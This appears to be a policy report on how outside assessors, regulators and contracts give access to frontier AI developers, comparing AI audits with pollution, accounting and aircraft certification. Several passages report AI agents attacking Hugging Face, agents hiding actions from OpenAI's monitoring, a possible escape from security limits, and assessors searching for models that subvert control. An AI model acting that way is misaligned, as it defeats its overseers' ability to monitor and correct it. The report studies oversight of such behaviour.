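| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks | Tests of a particular system, with heavy reliance on the company's statements | Errors in that system |
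| AAL-2 | Months | More non-public information, including records and reruns of some internal tests | Errors in the company's practice as well, if it is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Systems and processes across the company, including its use of computing power | Some deception, such as a large undisclosed training run |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Enough to check what auditors at lower levels take on trust | Any deception large enough to matter |

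Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and consider the two higher levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

For now, a developer could mislead even the most thorough auditor, for example by handing over records that look complete but omit a project. To notice the omission, the auditor would need a second source, such as an inventory of all the company's chips or an employee who happens to mention the project. Terms that let auditors interview employees and browse internal records therefore matter as much as terms about access to models.

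### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, as Anthropic had already pledged to do. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before publication. The agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November.

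| Assessor | Work | What OpenAI provides | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Looks for models that subvert their developer's control; six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant code and data, monitoring systems | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of monitoring is also planned | Checkpoints, records of training and test sessions, monitoring records | One selected run, with access to be agreed |
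| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw reasoning; selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI decides on any request for more |
| Goodfire | Monitors and debugs training runs | Access to the internal workings of models | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers |

(A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.)

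Apollo and Transluce have the most detailed terms. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. That promise is valuable, but Apollo will find it hard to check because it cannot inspect withheld files to see whether the stated reason is the real one.

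OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), do let Apollo disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

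OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two organizations disagree about access, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee. Transluce will also report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know where the assessors could not look. Most earlier evaluations have not disclosed this.

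These limits affect some conclusions much more than others. Transluce has what it needs to review the quality of a fixed set of alignment tests: the tests, the models and some transcripts. Apollo has a harder task. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make, one of which is that a model never attempted subversion during internal use. If a company used a model internally for twelve months, the assessor could examine only three of them, and a single incident was equally likely to fall in any month, the assessor would have a 75% chance of missing it. The chance could be higher if the company picked the months. A clean result would cover only the models and periods that OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo examine.

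### The distance from employee-like access

In October 2026, METR proposed a method for finding the worst plausible behaviour of a developer's AI agents. According to Mother Jones, independent experimenters would ideally have access comparable to an employee's to code and infrastructure, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. In a footnote to its November announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that its planned work with METR would be "less expansive" than this proposal.

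Within the narrower scope, METR can set its own priorities for the selected training run, change its searches as it learns more, and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can therefore follow up unexpected findings and may discover problems that nobody thought to put in a contract. But if investigating a finding requires access to another training run, METR needs a new agreement. OpenAI also said it "intends" to do this work and described the monitoring exercise as preliminarily agreed, so the METR terms were less settled than the others.

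Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. She objects that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Slack access matters because an assessor can request a document only if it knows or suspects that the document exists, and employees often learn about documents from conversations on other subjects.

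OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro reports that the company described the accord as covering independent assessments of its safety controls.

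The programme can meet the accord and still fall short of Altman's promise, as Mowshowitz argues. He welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but concludes, correctly, that the terms do not amount to employee-level access. Transluce, which has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, also states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The agreements are still a large step beyond earlier arrangements. In June, METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol through a software interface, with written answers to some of its questions. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Six people can read much more in four months, but access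 to more files helps little if a team has no time to read them.

The dispute has continued since the pilots were announced. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. An inconclusive report would accurately reflect the limited access, and would be more useful than a favourable one that readers took to cover the whole company.

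### The dismissed safety staff

In October, after the promise but before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. They later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced the November programme, he wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had real employee-level access rather than being hired for a specific job. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

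OpenAI disputes that it is retreating. It told NPR that the November agreements are a beginning and that access will grow as the industry learns what works. Transluce's plan for a broader assessment in early 2027 gives that claim some support, although the two sides have not finalised the details.

Korbak had inside knowledge of how OpenAI dealt with outside investigators, so his opinion of the terms carries weight. But he is also in a dispute with the company, which dismissed him. Readers can check his main point against the published terms without trusting either side. The timing of the dismissals and the employees' later criticism do not establish that OpenAI dismissed them for supporting outside access.

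The episode does show a weakness of access by contract. An embedded assessor relies on employees to explain the records and point out what is missing. If those employees believe, rightly or wrongly, that helping an outsider could cost them their jobs, the assessor may learn less even though its contractual rights haven't changed.

### What the European Commission can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must answer the Commission's requests. Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission a sequence of increasingly intrusive powers over general-purpose models.

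Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep, which covers the model's design, training process, data and computing resources. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the documentation also has to describe how the developer tested the model, including any adversarial testing. The Commission can then ask for any further information it needs to judge whether the developer complies.

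Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. The Commission can demand access through a software interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". On paper, this allows much more than black-box testing. The Commission may appoint independent experts for this work, who could come from the same small group of organisations that now work by contract but would have a legal mandate.

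Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a formal request, gives misleading information or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

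These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the Commission sent information requests that same month. Accounts differ on the exact date and on whether the companies had to answer. Under the Act, a developer has to answer a formal Article 91 request, whatever its tone. Such a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Answering is voluntary if a letter lacks those elements, if the question is part of a structured dialogue, or if the Commission sent the request before 2 August. The same rules apply to the further questions the Commission put to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn.

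The Act has limits too. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Once a model with systemic risk is on the EU market, its developer must also assess risks that stem from its development, which gives the Commission grounds to ask about earlier stages. But a model that a company keeps for its own research is much harder for the Commission to reach, and Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise from such models. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

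### Voluntary access for governments

The United States relies on companies' agreement for access to their AI models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for government testing of frontier models under a framework that the government has not published. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but needs authority from a statute to impose a general duty on private companies to hand over their models. The government also has leverage because AI companies want its contracts and goodwill.

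Keeping the framework secret is partly justified, because a published list of tests would help developers train their models to pass them. But the public then cannot tell how deep the access goes, how long it lasts or what result would cause concern, and knows less about the US government's testing than about the conditions of Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI.

American officials have also reportedly asked developers to let US agencies test new models before UK AISI does. If so, UK AISI could lose testing time that it can't spare. It had seven days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the launch, and would have had only three if a US agency had used the first four. A developer could avoid this by starting the process earlier or by giving both countries' agencies access at once, but UK AISI could not insist on either.

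### What each has obtained so far

So far, auditors who have to ask for access appear to have seen more than regulators with the power to demand source code. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The four companies gave METR access to their best internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information. The November agreements add checkpoints, training data and monitoring records. The Commission's reported steps are requests for information and further questions, which produce documents that the developer writes or selects.

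The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Commission, whose enforcement powers were only four months old in early December 2026. The Act also directs it towards documents before testing, while METR and Apollo had worked with these companies for years. The comparison therefore does not show that legal power is no help, but the Commission's legal right to access should not be counted as access it has had in practice.

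Some companies have agreed to give outsiders deep access, either willingly or under pressure. Some of that pressure came from governments. OpenAI, for example, cited the White House accord when it announced its programme. Companies can also narrow the access they have granted, as the argument over Apollo's pilot illustrates. If OpenAI refuses a request from Transluce, Transluce can tell the public, whereas the Commission can fine a developer that refuses a formal request and, if it finds a serious enough risk, keep the model off the European market.

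Lawsuits can also provide access. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In American civil cases, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, within limits set by a judge. If the case reaches that stage, the state could obtain the kind of internal messages that none of the four embedded assessors are allowed to read. However, the state would be looking for proof of past wrongdoing, and it would get the messages long after the events.

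## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An assessor with good access may still soften its report if the developer decides whether to invite it back. Independence from the developer has four parts, and an assessor can have some of them without the others:

- Selection: who picks the audit organisation and the people it sends.
- Payment: who pays, and whether the amount can depend on the findings.
- Repeat business: whether an unfavourable report could cost the auditor future work with the same client.
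- Publication: who decides what outsiders get to read.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can request cuts to Transluce's report. If a regulator appointed an auditor and billed the developer, the developer would pay without choosing the auditor. Government testers also answer to employers and can come under political pressure.

### When honesty pays

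Suppose an auditor cares only about money and discovers that its client has broken a rule. It can report the breach or hide it, and the better choice depends on four quantities:

- Δ, the added chance of losing the client if the auditor reports the breach
- *V*, the value of the future fees from that client
- *p*, the chance that someone catches the auditor if it hides the breach
- *F*, everything the auditor then loses, such as fines, compensation, its accreditation and other clients

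On average, honesty costs the auditor Δ*V* and hiding the breach costs it *pF*. The auditor therefore does better by reporting honestly when

*pF* > Δ*V*

In an example with invented numbers, the client's future fees are worth $1 million to the auditor, and an honest report raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 50%, so Δ is 0.4 and honesty costs $400,000 on average. If the auditor has a 5% chance of getting caught hiding the breach and would then lose $4 million, hiding it costs only $200,000 on average, so a purely selfish auditor would hide it.

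Each of the usual reforms changes one term.

| Reform | Term changed | Average cost of hiding | Average cost of honesty | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | $200,000 | $400,000 | Hide |
| Someone re-checks many reports | *p* rises from 5% to 20% | $800,000 | $400,000 | Report |
| Much heavier penalties | *F* rises from $4 million to $12 million | $600,000 | $400,000 | Report |
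| An outside body assigns the auditor | Δ falls from 0.4 to 0 | $200,000 | $0 | Report |
| The auditor must leave after one more year | *V* falls from $1 million to $200,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 | Report |

Heavier penalties only work up to a point, because an auditor with $5 million to its name can't lose $12 million.

The table omits paying auditors from a central fund because this may change nothing by itself. A client that chooses the auditor also decides who earns the fees, even if the fund pays them. Central payment does prevent the client from openly withholding the fee for an unfavorable report.

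An auditor may also profit from a false report immediately, by taking a bribe or by skipping expensive tests and making up the results. If this immediate gain is *G*, the condition for honesty becomes

*pF* > Δ*V* + *G*

In the example, assigning the auditor reduces Δ*V* to zero. But if the auditor can save $250,000 by inventing the results, an average penalty of $200,000 still won't deter it. Assignment may therefore need to come with re-checks and a fee that covers the work.

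### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the strongest test of these ideas, a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. On paper, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

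But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and often paid too little for a real audit. The average price was about 24,000 rupees ($480), whereas a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers privately that the reports were unreliable.

The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that the audit rules applied to. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

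- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

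Near the end of the trial, the engineers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The difference between the two sets of readings showed how much the auditors had misreported.

Under the old system, auditors had misreported many readings. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, they placed 93% of plants within the legal limit, and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found that 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. A false reading just under the limit kept a plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors reported 84.5% of readings as within the limit, but the engineers found only 55.7% were, so about 29% of readings were false passes.

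The new system reduced false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier psychological research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. The trial suggests that different incentives can overcome much of the problem even if that research is right.

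Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the control group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the highest readings are capped.

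This pattern probably arose because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had disconnected the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants, so the worst polluters had good reason to worry about an accurate report. The regulator's own separate inspections provided the evidence for such penalties. Honest audits might have done little to reduce pollution if nobody had acted on them.

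The trial cannot show which of the four changes made auditors more honest, because every plant in the new system got all four. Assignment lowers Δ, re-checks raise *p*, and a proper fee makes the tests affordable. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they also expected some of the changes to fail on their own.

They do offer weaker evidence about two parts of the package. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began, although something else could have changed at the same time. After auditors had their work re-checked at a plant under the old system, their reports on other such plants became more accurate, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

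It is uncertain how far the results apply to AI, and Duflo and colleagues warn against assuming that they hold in other sectors. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and get a comparable number, and a second AI assessor can rerun a benchmark, but two honest assessors could disagree about whether a model is deceptive. It is also hard to prove that an auditor who "found no evidence" of a dangerous capability was lying, since the auditor may have missed it. For such claims, *p* is likely to be small. Random assignment would also be difficult because only a handful of organisations have the skill to examine a frontier model from inside a company, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial.

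### Car testers, factory auditors and credit raters

Several larger studies point the same way, though none of them assigned auditors at random.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing facilities. Facilities with more nearby competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. In the inequality, competition raises Δ because a dissatisfied customer can easily go elsewhere.

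People who want more AI auditing usually also want more auditors. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, want the number of audit providers to grow rapidly. More auditors would bring more expertise and staff, but would also make it easier for developers to shop around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and propose standard terms of engagement to prevent it.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, and also when an individual auditor had been to the factory before. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the others in ways the study could not fully measure, so payment may not explain the whole difference. Auditors with less training also reported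 fewer violations, so a report that looks lenient can result from incompetence.

Credit ratings provide a similar comparison. A company that issues bonds usually pays the agency that rates them, but at some agencies the investors pay. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies from one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

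### Reputation, liability and the accountants

Defenders of private auditing reply that an auditor depends on its reputation. If a false report for one client is exposed, the auditor's signature becomes worth less to all the others. This potential loss increases *F* in the inequality. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example has 50 other clients worth $1 million each and would lose a quarter of them if the false report were exposed. *F* then rises from $4 million to $16.5 million, and the average cost of hiding the breach rises to $825,000, about twice the cost of honesty.

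There is real evidence for this. Skinner and Srinivasan, in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, published in 2012, examined what happened to the Japanese audit firm ChuoAoyama after a large accounting fraud at its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company. The regulator suspended the firm for two months in 2006, and about a quarter of its clients left. Lawsuits against auditors played almost no part in Japan, so the clients' departure suggests that reputation matters even without liability. (Some clients may simply have needed an auditor who was not suspended.)

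The evidence that liability improves audit quality is less clear. Lennox and Li (2012) studied British audit firms that switched to a legal form that limits their partners' personal liability, and found no evidence that audit quality fell.

The best-known counterexample is Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron until it collapsed in 2001. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than it could gain from a lenient audit. But the Houston partners who dealt with Enron depended on it much more, and their incentives mattered for this audit. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002 over documents it had destroyed, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned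 the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

After Enron, the United States left companies to choose and pay their auditors but began to inspect the auditors more closely. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a non-profit oversight board, the PCAOB, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricted what other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favor of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

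In 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% the year before, the PCAOB's inspectors still concluded that the auditor had signed its opinion without enough evidence. For the four largest American firms, the figure was 20%.

An audit is deficient if the auditor had not done enough to know that the company's accounts were right, though they may still have been right. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rate across all audits is probably lower than these percentages. Clients choose and pay nearly all of these auditors, so the percentages can't show whether another arrangement would work better. They do show that auditors still do a lot of inadequate work despite concern for their reputation, legal liability and regular inspection.

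Whether concern for reputation makes auditors stricter depends largely on who wants the report. Investors prefer companies with a trustworthy auditor, so a company that needs their money has a reason to hire a strict one. In Gujarat, the main reader was a regulator that the plants would have preferred to keep uninformed, so auditors gained from a reputation for leniency. The limit of three years per plant may have failed to solve the problem because an auditor known to be lenient could expect other plants to hire it.

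AI developers are somewhere in between. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR, a group known for critical reports, presumably because nobody would have trusted a lenient investigator. Insurers and business customers may also start demanding strict audits. But many of the people a dangerous model could harm are not customers and cannot reward a developer for choosing a strict auditor.

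### How AI evaluators get their money

Most non-profits that examine frontier models try to avoid the payment problem by refusing developers' money. METR relies on donors and foundations, and had secured about $71 million in pledges within six months, compared with $13.6 million in funding for all of 2024, according to the Greek business site Newmoney. METR received no fee for investigating the Hugging Face attack. Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

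Commercial evaluators need investors or customers. Vals AI, which tests how well models do specialised professional tasks, raised $40 million from investors. Anthropic pays Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. That payment is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators, which, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, include not holding shares in the developer or receiving funding from it. Anthropic says it pays because the work is urgent, and it favours paying for evaluations from pooled or public funds in the long run.

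An evaluator that refuses developers' fees but accepts donations still depends on its donors. A foundation that worries about AI disasters may be more impressed by alarming findings than by reassuring ones, which could push an evaluator towards false alarms. There is no clear evidence that this has happened at METR. Unlike developers, donors do not control access to the models, and they can support an evaluator that a developer has shut out.

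Access is a harder problem than fees. An evaluator that takes no fees still wants to be allowed back, so *V* in the inequality is not zero. Newmoney reports that Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability lab at the University of Pennsylvania, is concerned that evaluators may fear losing future collaborations if they publish negative findings.

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, reports that METR and its partner Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. The two groups also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. They stood by the findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their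 conclusions.

Their motive was at least partly public-spirited, since the public would learn less if developers stopped inviting outsiders. But a selfish evaluator that wanted to be invited back would also have reason to soften its wording, and readers of the report cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

One security measure that developers have discussed would increase this dependence. They want to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, so that secrets don't reach rivals. The worry is reasonable, but a small organisation whose best people can work at only one company has more to lose if that company ends the arrangement.

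### Selection and personal ties

Developers still choose who examines them. Mother Jones argues that if the assessments were truly independent, OpenAI could not set different terms for each assessor or have the final say on much of what they investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it has an interest in the dispute.) The objection is sound about selection, since no outside body assigned METR or Transluce, and OpenAI could decline to renew either agreement. But OpenAI chose organisations with a record of publishing unwelcome results, which a company looking for easy approval would be unlikely to do.

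Critics also object to personal connections. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the established evaluators too close to the leading companies. Others criticise the evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI.

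People in the field answer that it has always been small, and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to testing models. Both are true, and they make strict rules costly. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and that people wait before moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction. A long wait would weaken the conflict of interest, but the person's technical knowledge might be out of date by the end of it. Disclosure costs much less, and lets readers judge for themselves whether a marriage or a former job matters. (Several of the report's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would have to follow such rules but could also gain work from more auditing.)

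### The last word on publication

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed willing to let evaluators decide what to publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in which evaluators demanded independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

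As late as 5 October, however, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, according to The Indian Express. Some existing contracts barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

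The companies have good reason to want some control over what is published, since a detailed report could reveal trade secrets or teach people how to misuse a model. But a detail that a company has reason to keep secret may also be one of the audit's findings. For example, if an evaluator discovers that agents can switch off a company's monitoring software, a full account of how they do it would help an attacker, but readers can't judge how serious the weakness is without some account of it.

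A few days after Reuters reported on the negotiations, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

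The terms vary widely between evaluators, even at the same company.

| Arrangement in 2026 | The developer's control over publication | What the assessor can disclose about redactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | Only a broad summary is public, and OpenAI could redact it | Nothing specific to the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | No veto, but narrowly defined redactions | It can challenge them publicly |
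| SecureBio at Anthropic, from October | Anthropic must approve publication | Not announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of an Anthropic risk report and may get broader rights afterward. Making new evaluators earn the right to publish gives them a strong reason to please Anthropic in their first report, when outsiders know least about how strict they are.

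The summer review at OpenAI had the most restrictive disclosure terms of the four, yet its results were unfavourable. METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system, and a possible way for its coding agents to escape their security limits. The public got a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in the safeguards it has in use, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs. The evaluators were evidently willing to criticise OpenAI, but readers saw only part of the criticism and could not learn what OpenAI had removed.

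A column in the Financial Express sensibly proposes letting the developer correct factual errors and identify dangerous details, while the evaluator keeps control of its conclusions and an independent security expert decides what to withhold. Someone would still have to choose and pay the expert, but the expert would have a much narrower job than the evaluator and could work for many companies.

OpenAI's newer agreements allow more disclosure than the summer review did. Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, and Transluce will send an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But if Transluce finds that an internal-only model deceives its users, the agreement allows it to tell OpenAI and that committee but not to publish the result.

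## Certification that regulators delegate to others

In delegated certification, the law requires a certificate before a product goes on sale, but the regulator leaves some or all of the checking to a private body or the manufacturer's own staff. The manufacturer cannot sell the product without a favourable result, which gives the checker a power that METR and Transluce lack. But the manufacturer usually still employs the checker, or chooses and pays it.

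### Why states delegate, and to whom

Regulators delegate because they have too many products to check, too few specialists and too little money. An engineer who understands the flight controls of a new airliner probably works for the company that is building it. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on delegation for more than 50 years, and increasingly as aircraft have become more complex. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

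That figure complicates a finding by Stein and colleagues, who list aviation among the industries where public bodies are heavily involved in developing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. The FAA does have a role at every stage, but that role can involve very little of the work.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who chooses the checker | Who grants approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US aircraft certification | The manufacturer's own staff, acting for the FAA, and the FAA itself | The manufacturer, under FAA procedures | The FAA |
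| EU medical devices | A notified body, which is a private organisation that a member state has designated | The manufacturer | The notified body |
| US third-party device review | An accredited private reviewer | The manufacturer | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |

A manufacturer's own staff see more of the product than an outside body does, but they depend on the manufacturer for pay and promotion.

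### How the FAA certified the 737 MAX

Boeing applied in June 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX, an updated version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The process went roughly like this:

1. The FAA and Boeing settled which rules applied. Because the MAX was a modified aircraft, some parts had to meet current rules and others only older ones.
2. Boeing told the FAA which changes from the previous model were significant.
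3. The FAA decided which tasks to keep and which to delegate.
4. Boeing's engineers ran tests and wrote safety analyses. For delegated tasks, Boeing employees called authorised representatives decided on the FAA's behalf whether the results met the rules.
5. The FAA reviewed the work it considered riskiest and issued the certificate in March 2017.

The FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood or low-risk designs and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

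One of the changes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger, repositioned engines made the aircraft less stable in some situations. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

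### What the FAA was and was not told

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure used about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others to reconstruct much of what Boeing knew.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that any of the four authorised representatives who knew of this told the FAA |
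| 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra costs, certification work and training; an authorised representative agreed | No evidence that the representative told the FAA |
| 2016 | An authorised representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | The representative did not tell the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS that also worked at low speed; within hours, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | Officials agreed to the removal without knowing of the redesign |

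The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with its request about the manual. It also acknowledged that some of these omissions broke no rule. For instance, Boeing did not have to report the simulator result, although federal guidelines are based on pilots responding within four seconds.

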